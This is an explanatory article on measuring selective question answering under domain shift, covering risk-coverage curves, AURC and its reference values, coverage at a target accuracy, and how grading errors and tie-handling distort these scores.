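# Measuring question answering abstention when accuracy falls: risk-coverage curves, coverage at a target accuracy, AUROC and calibration error

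## Answering or abstaining, and what changes in a new domain

In selective question answering, a system can decline to answer. It produces an answer to every question and scores each one, then shows the answer if the score is high enough and abstains otherwise. A good system withholds the answers that would have been wrong and shows the right ones. The idea is older than language models. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020), whose experiment shaped later work on abstention in unfamiliar domains, cites a 1957 article by C. K. Chow on character recognition.

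Scoring a system that can abstain is hard because an abstention is neither right nor wrong. Plain accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, counts an abstention as an error, so guessing can never lower the score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that evaluations of this sort reward language models for guessing. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that four dominant benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) give no credit for declining to answer. Counting only wrong answers rewards abstention too much, since a system that refuses every question gets a perfect score.

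*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with both faults. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly and 4.95% correctly, compared with 8% and 72% for the second. These rates don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions where its confidence was highest.

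### Confidence, coverage and risk

Confidence is the score attached to an answer. The system only compares this score with a threshold, so it doesn't have to be a probability. A scale from 0 to 100 works as well as one from 0 to 1, as long as higher scores go with answers that are more likely to be right. An abstention method is a way of producing this score.

Suppose a test has N questions, and at some threshold the system shows C right answers and E wrong ones. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, write the two basic quantities in these counts:

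Coverage = (C + E) / N

Risk = E / (C + E)

Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. (In conformal prediction, a technique that returns a set of candidate answers, "coverage" instead means how often the set contains the right one.) Base accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right when it must answer all of them, so risk at full coverage is one minus base accuracy. A system that always abstains has zero coverage, and its risk is undefined because it gives no answers.

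Suppose a model answers five questions with confidences of 0.95 (right), 0.90 (right), 0.80 (wrong), 0.70 (right) and 0.40 (wrong). Its base accuracy is three in five, or 60%.

| Threshold | Answers shown | Wrong among them | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 25% |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 100% | 40% |

Lowering the threshold never reduces coverage. It usually raises risk, but lowering it from 0.75 to 0.65 adds one more correct answer, so risk falls.

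An abstention method of this kind can only rank answers, not correct them. Base accuracy therefore depends on the answering model, and the quality of the ranking depends on the abstention method. Risk at a given coverage depends on both, which causes much of the difficulty in measuring abstention in a new domain.

### Deciding which answers are right

Measuring risk and base accuracy requires a grader, while measuring coverage does not. The older graders compare strings. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) defined two such graders for the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Exact match gives credit only if the answer is identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It treats the answer and the reference as unordered bags of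 words and takes the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer). When a question has several references, the highest score counts.

An example from the SQuAD paper shows how exact match and F1 differ. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the answer is "monsoon trough", the exact match score is 0. Precision is 1 because both words of the answer occur in the reference. Recall is 0.5 because they are two of the reference's four words, not counting "the". F1 is therefore 0.67. People who answered SQuAD questions scored 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1, and most of their mismatches were trivial differences like this one.

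Risk requires every answer to be marked right or wrong, so F1 scores need a cut-off. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 0.5 when comparing exact match and F1 with a third kind of grader, a language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer and judges the answer correct or incorrect. The average correlation with human labels for 1,288 answers from eight models was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best of the three language-model judges. Exact match marks "93.5%" wrong when the reference is "93.5".

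Exact match errs mostly by marking correct answers wrong. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses by hand, with a chatbot proposing the labels. They confirmed all 64 that exact match had marked right, and decided that 40 it had marked wrong were correct. They had chosen the sample to cover particular patterns of grading and filtering, so 40 in 150 is not an error rate, but it does suggest that exact match underestimates base accuracy. The effect can be large in a new domain. Kamath and colleagues sampled 100 confident errors on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and found that 62% were valid alternative answers or answers that began or ended a few words off.

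The choice of grader can also change a study's conclusions. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a language model grader agreed with hand-checked labels on 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies, compared with 83.8% for a rule-based string matcher. Switching between the two graders changed the outcome of two of the study's hypothesis tests.

### Errors, unanswerable questions and unfamiliar inputs

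The word "abstention" is also used for two related tasks, and results from one task do not carry over to another. In selective question answering, the system should abstain when its own answer would be wrong, which depends on the particular model. One related task is to determine whether a question has an answer at all, which depends on the question and the passage that comes with it. The other is to determine whether an input resembles the training data, which depends on the input and the training set.

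A model trained on encyclopedia passages might be asked who was mayor of a town in 1950 when the passage covers only the town's founding. No reader could answer that from the passage. A slangy match report from a fan site is unfamiliar input, but the model may well pick out the right name when asked who scored. If the model is given an ordinary encyclopedia paragraph containing two dates and picks the wrong one, it should have abstained, even though the question was answerable and familiar.

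Kamath and colleagues tested whether confidence scores built for selective answering could also identify unanswerable questions. They used SQuAD 2.0, which adds such questions to SQuAD, and labeled a question unanswerable when confidence fell below the threshold that worked best. Their two methods scored 54.0% and 53.1%, hardly better than the 48.9% from always choosing the more common label. Training the answering model on unanswerable questions barely changed how well it abstained on answerable ones.

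Benchmarks for unanswerable questions have their own measures. Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, describe AbstentionBench as a combination of 20 datasets covering six situations, including false premises, stale information and questions with no known answer. Its recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and its precision is the share of the model's abstentions that are on unanswerable questions. Abstaining on an answerable question that the model would have got wrong therefore lowers precision, even though it is the right decision in selective question answering.

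Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also a poor way to measure confidence. Kamath and colleagues trained a detector to predict whether a question came from the familiar dataset and used its output as a confidence score. This score did worse than the answering model's own probabilities. The base accuracies in their experiment explain why.

### The 2020 experiment

The answering model was BERT-base, a small language model by today's standards, trained on SQuAD. It is an extractive model, which means it assigns a probability to every stretch of text in the passage and answers with the most probable one. SQuAD was the source domain, and five other datasets served as new domains. Each run used one of the five as the unknown new domain, which appeared only in the test, and another as the known new domain, from which the developers could use 2,000 examples in advance. With five choices for the unknown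 domain and four for the known one, there are 20 pairings, and most of the published results are averages over all 20. This setup simulates the position of a developer who can foresee some unfamiliar questions, but not the ones that users will actually ask. Each test set combined 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from the unknown domain, and answers were graded by exact match.

The baseline abstention method, MaxProb, uses the model's probability for its chosen answer as the confidence. The main alternative was a calibrator, a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answer is right. The calibrator was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Its seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and BERT's five highest probabilities. It was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions that BERT had not trained on and 1,600 from the known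 new domain, with 400 more of each for tuning. When both methods use the same BERT model, they score the same answers, so they have the same accuracy when they answer every question and differ only in how they rank the answers. On average, the calibrator ranked them better and answered more questions than MaxProb at the same accuracy.

The base accuracies of the model trained on SQuAD alone were as follows.

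| Dataset | Material | Base accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (source domain) | Wikipedia passages | 80.95% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions, web snippets | 48.43% |
| HotpotQA | Questions that require combining several facts | 44.88% |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia passages | 42.78% |
| NewsQA | Long news articles | 40.45% |
| SearchQA | Web snippets | 17.98% |

Accuracy falls steeply in a new domain but stays well above zero. A system that refused all 4,000 TriviaQA questions because they were out of domain would have lost more than 1,900 right answers. The same policy would have been a much better trade-off on SearchQA, where it would have lost about 720 right answers and avoided about 3,280 wrong ones.

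These figures depend on both the training data and the questions. Adding 2,000 SearchQA questions to BERT's training raised its SearchQA accuracy from 17.98% to 59.80%, whereas adding 2,000 NewsQA questions raised it only to 20.40%. The accuracy that a given confidence score corresponds to also changes in a new domain. At a MaxProb confidence of 0.6, answers were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time elsewhere.

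BERT is now an old model, but the design is still in use. Terven and colleagues paired Qwen3-14B, a far larger model, with a separate selector trained on TriviaQA, then applied the selector to NQ-Open without refitting it. Low base accuracy also persists, at least among small models. Moon tested twelve open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and they got between 35% and 61% of 1,000 short factual questions right when they had to answer them all.

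Zhang and colleagues report risk, coverage, the area under the risk-coverage curve, and AUROC (the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one). A model trained to abstain by itself has a fixed coverage, so they compare risks at that coverage. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 159 papers on uncertainty in language models and found that 146 test uncertainty against correctness, 81 of them with ranking measures alone. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a stated amount t for an abstention, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

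### Two invented methods

Two invented abstention methods, A and B, show what affects a measure more clearly than real methods, which differ in too many ways at once. Both sort the same answers, from a model with a base accuracy of 60%, into a high-confidence group and a low-confidence group. Method A puts 40% of the right answers and 2% of the wrong ones in its high-confidence group, while Method B puts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones there. For 1,000 questions, that gives the following counts.

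| Group | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, high confidence | 240 | 8 | 248 |
| Method A, low confidence | 360 | 392 | 752 |
| Method B, high confidence | 480 | 80 | 560 |
| Method B, low confidence | 120 | 320 | 440 |

Every answer in a method's high group has higher confidence than every answer in its low group. The order within each group is random, so a threshold that falls inside a group accepts a random subset of that group's answers. Method A is stricter. Method B's high group has twice as many right answers as Method A's and ten times as many wrong ones.

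The methods' percentages don't depend on the model's 60% accuracy, so we can lower the accuracy without changing them. If the model got only 300 of the 1,000 questions right, Method A would still put 40% of those 300 into its high group. With real methods, a new domain can shift the percentages too, as MaxProb's behaviour at 0.6 suggests.

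## The risk-coverage curve and the area under it

A single threshold gives one coverage and one risk. Two abstention methods rarely have the same coverage, so their risks at a single threshold are hard to compare. The risk-coverage curve avoids this problem by plotting a method's risk at every coverage, from one question answered to all of them. The area under the curve (AURC) summarizes it as one number, and lower is better.

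### Building the curve

To plot a risk-coverage curve for ten answers from a model with a base accuracy of 60%, we sort the answers from highest confidence to lowest. We then accept the first answer, the first two, the first three, and so on, recording coverage and risk at each step.

| Rank | Answer | Wrong so far | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | right | 0 | 20% | 0% |
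| 3 | wrong | 1 | 30% | 33.3% |
| 4 | right | 1 | 40% | 25.0% |
| 5 | right | 1 | 50% | 20.0% |
| 6 | wrong | 2 | 60% | 33.3% |
| 7 | right | 2 | 70% | 28.6% |
| 8 | right | 2 | 80% | 25.0% |
| 9 | wrong | 3 | 90% | 33.3% |
| 10 | wrong | 4 | 100% | 40.0% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the curve. It jumps at each wrong answer and falls gradually with the right answers that follow. The jumps shrink from left to right. The error at rank 3 adds 33 points of risk, while the one at rank 9 adds only 8. Every ranking of these ten answers ends at 40% risk at full coverage, because by then the system has accepted all ten.

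AURC is the average of the ten risks, which is 0.239 here. For n answers:

AURC = (1/n) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)

Rₖ = (wrong answers among the k most confident) / k

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret this average as the expected risk when the target coverage is chosen uniformly at random. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the same formula for language models. Kamath and colleagues multiply the area by 100 and call the result AUC.

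Confidence scores affect the curve only through the order in which they rank the answers, so squaring every score between 0 and 1 does not change it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) concludes that, for the same reason, recalibration does little for abstention if it only rescales a model's probabilities.

### From a theoretical limit to a test score

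The risk-coverage curve began as a tool of learning theory. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) plotted risk on the horizontal axis and coverage on the vertical axis, and asked which combinations a learning algorithm could achieve with a given amount of training data. A point was achievable if some algorithm would, with high probability, produce a classifier with at least that coverage and at most that risk. The curve was the border between achievable points and unachievable ones. It ran from the highest coverage at which zero risk is certain to full coverage at the lowest achievable risk. Even in the noise-free problems they studied, where some available classifier is always right, they found cases in which a linear classifier could guarantee zero risk only by rejecting every input.

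Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, introduced the area under the risk-coverage curve as a score for confidence methods. Researchers had not agreed on how to compare these methods, with some using measures that treat confidence as a probability and others using AUROC. Geifman and his co-authors kept a trained model and its answers fixed, ranked the answers by each confidence score, and drew the curve for each ranking from a test set. In one example, an image classifier tested on 10,000 pictures had a risk of about 29% at full coverage and about 6% at half coverage.

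Question answering research uses the 2018 curve, which describes one model with one confidence score on one test set and therefore changes when the questions change. The 2010 curve describes a learning problem.

### Two reference values

An area of 0.239 is hard to judge without knowing the areas for a useless ranking and a perfect ranking of the same answers. Both follow from the error rate r, which is one minus base accuracy.

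If the confidence scores are random, the accepted answers contain, on average, the same share of errors as the whole test set. The risk-coverage curve is therefore a flat line at the overall error rate r, and the area under it is also r, or 0.40 for a model with 60% base accuracy. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective prediction to identifying molecules, uses this flat line as its baseline.

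The best possible ranking puts every right answer above every wrong one. Write a for base accuracy and c for coverage. Up to c = a, the system accepts only right answers and risk is zero. Beyond that point it has used up its right answers, so accuracy is a/c and risk is 1 − a/c. The area is the integral of 1 − a/c from a to 1:

Best possible AURC ≈ (1 − a) + a × ln(a) = r + (1 − r) × ln(1 − r)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At r = 0.4, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.6 × (−0.511), or 0.0935. It is approximate because a real test set has a finite number of steps. In their image example, Geifman and colleagues got 0.04802 from the exact sum and 0.04800 from the integral. The approximation is rougher for the ten answers above, where the exact best value is 0.113. The ranking in the table scores 0.239, a little over halfway from random to best.

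The best possible area is above zero because at high coverage the system has to accept errors, however its answers are ranked. This value also assumes a ranking made with hindsight, since some questions are ambiguous and no score computed before grading could sort their answers perfectly. Kamath and colleagues warn that a real method may not be able to reach it. Because both reference values change with base accuracy, Geifman and colleagues also proposed an excess version of the area, which subtracts the best possible value, and later researchers added a normalised version.

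The 2020 experiment is a good check on the formula. Half of each test set came from SQuAD and half from a new domain, so the base accuracy of the pooled set is the average of the accuracies on the two halves.

| New domain | Pooled base accuracy | Best possible area × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.69% | 7.13 |
| HotpotQA | 62.92% | 7.93 |
| Natural Questions | 61.87% | 8.43 |
| NewsQA | 60.70% | 9.00 |
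| SearchQA | 49.47% | 15.72 |
| Average | 59.93% | 9.64 |

Kamath and colleagues report a "best possible" area of 9.64. The formula gives the same figure from the five base accuracies alone, so the figure does not depend on the abstention method. They also report a best possible area of 8.83 for BERT models trained on 2,000 extra questions from the known new domain. The formula gives that figure too, when averaged over the 20 pairings of known and unknown domains.

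MaxProb's area fell from 20.54 to 19.61 with the same extra training, a drop of 0.93. The area for the best possible ranking fell by 0.81, so the extra training seems to have improved the answers much more than their order.

On these test sets, random ranking would give an area of 40.07 and the best possible ranking 9.64. MaxProb's area was 20.54. The calibrator's was 19.27 when it trained on SQuAD alone and 18.47 when it also trained on data from the known new domain. Removing BERT's probabilities from the calibrator's inputs raised its area to 26.41.

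Kamath and colleagues also tried test-time dropout, running BERT 30 times with random parts of the network switched off. Using the answer's average probability over the runs as confidence gave an area under the curve of 18.35, where lower is better. Using agreement between the runs, with low variance meaning high confidence, gave a worse result of 28.13. A calibrator that used the dropout outputs did best at 17.31, about three-quarters of the way from the random score to the best possible one.

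### Methods A and B

Method A's high group has 248 answers, 8 of them wrong, so its risk stays at 3.2% up to a coverage of 24.8%. Beyond that, the system adds answers from its low group, where 52% are wrong, and risk rises to 40%. Method B's risk stays at 14.3% up to a coverage of 56%, then rises faster because 73% of its low group is wrong. The area under the curve, which is the risk averaged over all coverages, is 0.231 for Method A and 0.210 for Method B.

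The curves cross at about 32% coverage. Method A has the lower risk below that point, and Method B has the lower risk above it. Method B has the smaller area under its curve because its risk is lower over about two-thirds of the range, but at 20% coverage its risk is more than four times Method A's.

These two areas depend on how ties are handled. All answers in a group have the same confidence, and the calculation above breaks ties at random. The standard finite-sample formula in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) accepts tied answers all at once. It assigns each answer the risk calculated over all answers with equal or higher confidence, which raises the areas to 0.309 and 0.256.

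*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of abstention in scientific reasoning, joins the thresholds with straight lines. Methods A and B have only two thresholds each. If risk is assumed to be flat below the first threshold, straight lines give an area of 0.171 for Method A and 0.199 for Method B, which reverses their order. Straight lines underestimate risk between the thresholds, because actual risk rises steeply as soon as the low-confidence group is included.

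The three conventions give nearly the same results when there are thousands of distinct scores. The results can differ a lot when confidence is a yes-or-no flag or a round number in the model's output, so a paper using such scores should include its rule for handling ties.

### How much one error costs

A wrong answer at rank i counts towards the risk at every coverage from i answers upwards. With k answers accepted it adds 1/k to the risk. Averaging over all n steps gives its total contribution to the area:

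wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n)

AURC is the sum of these weights over the wrong answers. In the ten-answer example, the wrong answers are at ranks 3, 6, 9 and 10, and their weights of 0.143, 0.065, 0.021 and 0.010 add up to 0.239, as before. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) derives the same expression to show how unequal the weights are. For 1,000 answers, the weights are as follows.

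| Rank of the error | Addition to AURC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0075 |
| 10 | 0.0047 |
| 100 | 0.0023 |
| 500 | 0.0007 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 |

When 1,000 answers are ranked from most to least confident, an error at the first rank adds about 7,500 times as much to the area under the risk-coverage curve as an error at the last. The amount an error adds is the weight of its rank. The weights sum to one, so the average is 0.001, and only roughly the top 37% of ranks have a higher weight than that. The top tenth of the ranking has a third of the total weight.

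The effect is large in a short list. Moving the wrong answer at rank 3 of the ten-answer table to rank 1, while keeping the other nine in the same relative order, raises the area from 0.239 to 0.389. That is close to the 0.40 of a random ranking, although the other nine answers are still fairly well ordered.

Traub and colleagues call this an excessive weight on confident errors. The weight follows directly from treating all coverages alike, since an error ranked among the most confident answers is shown to users at nearly every coverage and makes up a large share of what they see at low coverage. Whether the weight is excessive depends on whether low coverages matter in the application.

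An error's weight in AURC depends only on its rank, so a wrong drug dose and a wrong film title at the same rank add the same amount. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical risk at every coverage, and so identical AURC, while one does more harm because its harmful errors are the confident ones. It also constructs pairs of systems that AURC ranks in the opposite order from a measure that weights errors by harm.

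### Misgraded answers

When a grader marks a right answer wrong, the area goes up by the weight of that answer's rank. Grading mistakes at the top of the ranking therefore raise the area the most, and confident "errors" are often grading mistakes. Kamath and colleagues sampled from the calibrator's 1,000 most confident errors on TriviaQA and found that 62% of the sample were acceptable answers. In a matching sample from HotpotQA, the share was 34%. NewsQA was the known new domain both times.

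Shares this high can arise even if the grader is no worse on confident answers than on others. Suppose it marks 10% of right answers wrong, regardless of confidence. Method A's high group has 240 right answers, so the grader adds 24 false errors to the 8 real ones, and 75% of the apparent errors in that group are false. In the low group, it adds 36 false errors to 392 real ones, so only 8% are false. A good abstention method leaves few real errors among its most confident answers, so most of the apparent errors there are false.

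Grading mistakes that are unrelated to confidence raise every method's area without changing the order. If the grader wrongly rejects a share f of correct answers, the measured risk at each coverage is, on average, f + (1 − f) × true risk, and the same equation holds for the area. With f at 10%, Method A's area rises from 0.231 to 0.308 and Method B's from 0.210 to 0.289, so the gap between them shrinks by a tenth.

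Grading mistakes are more serious when they correlate with one method's confidence. Suppose five of the eight answers graded wrong in Method A's high group were actually right, and Method B had put the same five in its low group. Correcting these five grades out of 1,000 raises base accuracy by only half a percentage point, but it lowers Method A's area by 0.012 and Method B's by 0.001, which halves the gap between the methods.

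Most research on how grading errors affect the evaluation of confidence scores has used AUROC. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) separates grading errors that are independent of the confidence score from those correlated with it, and identifies response length as a source of spurious correlation between the errors and the score. *MCQA-Eval* (2025) added random noise to correctness scores and found that the ranking of confidence measures became unstable.

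*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) compared seven confidence methods under automated judges of different quality. On questions from the AmbigQA dataset, answered by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best method had a true AUROC of 0.78 and the worst 0.58. The poorest judges lowered the best method's measured AUROC by 0.31 on average and raised the worst method's by 0.25, which reversed their order. Good judges changed both scores by only 0.02. With the same model on TriviaQA, however, good judges lowered the best method's score by 0.11.

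Traub and colleagues compared two image classification methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. One had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC than the other, but a worse AURC. Of its 446 errors, a handful of very confident ones were mostly responsible for the worse AURC, and four of them account for the first four peaks in its risk curve. The pictures behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled.

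If there is time to check only some grades by hand, the most confident errors are a reasonable place to start, because they have the most weight in the area under the curve. The check should cover the top of every method's confidence ranking, since correcting the grades for only one method would favour that method.

### Estimating the area from a sample

The area under the curve on a test set differs from the area on the whole population of questions a system might face, because the test set is only a sample. Zhou and colleagues define the population value and prove how the usual estimate of it behaves. In the population, an error's weight is −ln(p), where p is the share of answers with higher confidence. An error with 10% of answers above it therefore weighs 2.3 times as much as an average error, and an error with 50% above it weighs 0.69 times as much.

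However, p is unknown. A sample gives an answer's rank among the n tested, which only approximates its place in the population. Zhou and colleagues show that the resulting weights are biased in general. They are slightly too high for unconfident answers and too low for confident ones, and the bias shrinks as the sample grows.

The largest weights are also the least certain. For the top-ranked of 1,000 answers, the paper's formula for the mean squared error implies that the weight is typically off by about 17%.

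The estimated area still converges to the population value as the number of questions n increases, and its error shrinks in proportion to √(ln(n)/n). The error of an ordinary average shrinks slightly faster, in proportion to 1/√n. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 questions cuts the error of the estimated area by about 45%, compared with 50% for an ordinary average.

Zhou and colleagues tested the theory by splitting large test sets of images and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 examples and comparing each batch's area with that of the full set. The usual estimate came steadily closer to the full-set area as batches grew. A simpler approximation from Franc and colleagues, which divides by n at every step instead of by the number of accepted answers, stayed well below the true value.

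These results assume that the test questions come from the population of interest, and Zhou and colleagues leave changes of domain to future work. A large SQuAD test set can give a precise estimate of the area under the curve on SQuAD, but that estimate may not hold for TriviaQA.

When two methods rank the same answers, resampling the questions for both at once gives a direct estimate of the uncertainty in the difference between their areas. Kamath and colleagues did this 1,000 times. The calibrator's area was 1.1 points lower than MaxProb's on the retrained BERT, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.69.

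### Coverages that nobody would use

AURC averages risk over all coverage levels with equal weight, so risk at 3% coverage counts as much as risk at 80%. A help desk that answers only 3% of questions is useless, and one that has to be right 95% of the time may never operate near full coverage. AURC can therefore reward a method for performing well at coverage levels no one would use.

Some researchers compute the area over only part of the range for this reason. *ReDAct* (2026), which hands decisions from a small language model to a larger one when the small model is unsure, uses a related area measure based on answer quality. It leaves out rejection rates above 50% because rejecting too many answers can make quality look artificially high.

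The range of coverages included can change which method has the lower average risk. Over coverages from 50% to 100%, Method A's average risk is 35% and Method B's is 28%. Over coverages up to 50%, Method A's is 11% and Method B's is 14%. If the range starts at zero, Method A has the lower average risk for any upper limit below about 62%.

A method with a lower area can still be riskier at some coverages. Of methods A and B, the one with the lower area is much riskier at low coverage. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) argues instead that a method with a low area is consistently safe at any coverage. Yet the paper reports a milder conflict in its own experiments, where one method had a good area and did better at coverages of 50% to 70%, but did worse at the 80% coverage used for the main comparison.

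Traub and colleagues defend measures that cover the whole range of coverage, although they want to replace AURC with a generalised version. They accept that risk at a fixed threshold is the right measure for a particular application, such as telling a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong. But someone developing a general method doesn't know which threshold its users will choose, and a comparison at one arbitrary threshold can mislead. If some coverages are known to be irrelevant, they suggest computing the area over the rest.

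This is a good reason to look at more than one coverage, but a weaker reason to weight all coverages equally, which is also an assumption about how people will use the system. Kamath and colleagues report both the area under the full curve and the coverage at two fixed accuracies.

A paper that computes the area over only part of the coverage range has to state that range, or other researchers can't reproduce the number. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to repeat an earlier study of confidence in step-by-step reasoning that had not stated its range. Details in the earlier paper supported different ranges, so the replication computed the area both over the full range and up to a coverage of 73.7%. The choice made little difference in this case, since a simple measure of uncertainty at the last reasoning step beat a count of irregularities along the way in six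 of eight comparisons with either range.

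## Coverage at a target accuracy

Coverage at a target accuracy is the largest share of questions a system can answer while its accuracy on them stays at or above the target. People who deploy a question answering system often start from such a target, for example that 80% of the answers it shows must be right, and need to know how many questions it can answer while meeting it. Some papers state the target as a risk, so coverage at 20% risk means the same as coverage at 80% accuracy.

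The ten ranked answers used earlier to draw the risk-coverage curve have these accuracies:

| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 67% | 75% | 80% | 67% | 71% | 75% | 67% | 60% |

Accuracy meets an 80% target at coverages of 10%, 20% and 50%, but not at 30% or 40%. Coverage at 80% accuracy is the largest of these, 50%. One finds it by starting with all ten answers and removing the least confident one at a time until accuracy reaches the target. Adding answers from the most confident down, and stopping when accuracy first misses the target, would give only 20%. The dip at 30% and 40% doesn't matter because a deployed system uses a single threshold. However, taking the largest of several crossings favours lucky ones, so the result from a small test set tends to be too high.

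A method that never reaches the target accuracy has a coverage of zero. Some papers print a dash instead, and leaving those cases out inflates the method's average coverage across datasets.

The measure uses the best threshold for the test set, which nobody could know before grading the answers. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) chose this definition in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, a paper on questions about pictures, to compare confidence scores without also testing how well someone picked the threshold. In practice the threshold has to be chosen using other questions, often from the source domain.

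### The ceiling set by base accuracy

The best possible ranking accepts every right answer first and then adds wrong ones until accuracy falls to the target. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and the target is 80%, it can show those 600 answers plus 150 wrong ones, for a coverage of 75%. For base accuracy a and a higher target t:

Highest possible coverage = a / t

If base accuracy is at or above the target, every method has 100% coverage, even one with random confidence scores. BERT got 80.95% of SQuAD questions right in the 2020 experiment, so coverage at 80% accuracy could not distinguish between abstention methods on SQuAD alone. When base accuracy is below the target, random scores give coverage close to zero on a large test set.

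The average base accuracy over the pooled test sets of Kamath and colleagues was 59.93%. Dividing it by target accuracies of 0.8 and 0.9 gives 74.91% and 66.59%, which match the paper's "best possible" coverages of 74.92% and 66.59% except for rounding. Like the best possible AURC, these coverages depend only on the answering model.

The formula can overstate the best possible coverage when answers can earn partial credit. Whitehead and colleagues graded answers by how many of ten human annotators had given the same one. Their most accurate model, CLIP-ViL, had a base accuracy of 70.01%. Its best possible coverage at 20% risk was 87.51%, which matches the formula. At 1% risk, the formula gives 70.72%, but the actual maximum was 65.71%. Partially correct answers add some risk, so a system with a very strict target has to abstain on some of them.

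### Results of the 2020 experiment

The table adds coverage at two target accuracies to the areas given earlier for Kamath and colleagues' methods. All the methods rank answers from the same BERT model, trained only on SQuAD.

| Abstention method | AURC × 100 | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 20.54 | 48.23% | 21.07% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 19.27 | 53.67% | 26.68% |
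| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known new domain | 18.47 | 56.06% | 29.42% |
| Same calibrator with test-time dropout | 17.31 | 59.99% | 34.99% |
| Best possible ranking | 9.64 | 74.92% | 66.59% |

At 80% accuracy, the calibrator trained with data from a known new domain answered about 630 more of the 8,000 test questions than MaxProb, and about 500 of the extra answers were right. In relative terms, its coverage was 16% higher than MaxProb's at 80% accuracy and 40% higher at 90%. More than half of the gain at 80% accuracy came from training a calibrator at all, since the version trained only on SQuAD had coverage 5.4 points higher than MaxProb's.

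Retraining the BERT models on 2,000 extra questions from the known new domain raised MaxProb's coverage at 80% accuracy from 48.23% to 51.75% and the ceiling from 74.92% to 76.80%. The calibrator gained more than twice as much coverage with no change in the ceiling.

In the table, all three measures put the methods in the same order, except for two weaker ones, the calibrator without BERT's probabilities and the variance under dropout. The calibrator had the better area (26.41, against 28.13 for the dropout method), and their coverages at 80% accuracy were almost equal, at 24.57% and 24.50%. At 90% accuracy, the dropout method's coverage was 15.40%, while the calibrator's was 0.08%, or about six questions in 8,000, which is too few to be useful.

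### How selective a method has to be

Whether a method meets the target depends on how much more readily it accepts right answers than wrong ones. Let u be the share of all right answers that the system accepts, and v the share of all wrong answers. With base accuracy a, the accepted answers contain right and wrong ones in the ratio a × u to (1 − a) × v. For accuracy to be at least t, this ratio must be at least t to 1 − t. Rearranging gives the acceptance condition:

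u / v ≥ odds(t) / odds(a), where odds(x) = x / (1 − x)

The odds that an answer is right are 1.5 at a base accuracy of 60% and 4 at a target accuracy of 80%. To reach that target, the system must therefore accept right answers at 2.67 times the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. For a target of 90%, the required ratio is 6.

Method A's high group has 40% of the right answers and 2% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 20. That is far above 2.67, so the system can also accept part of the low group. If it accepts a share x of that group at random, u is 0.4 + 0.6x and v is 0.02 + 0.98x. The ratio falls to 2.67 when x is 17.2%, giving coverage of 37.7%. Method B's high group has a ratio of only 4, but the group is much larger. Adding 13.8% of the low group brings coverage to 62.1%.

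| Target accuracy | Required ratio | Method A's coverage | Method B's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.56 | 54.8% | 76.6% |
| 80% | 2.67 | 37.7% | 62.1% |
| 85% | 3.78 | 32.7% | 56.7% |
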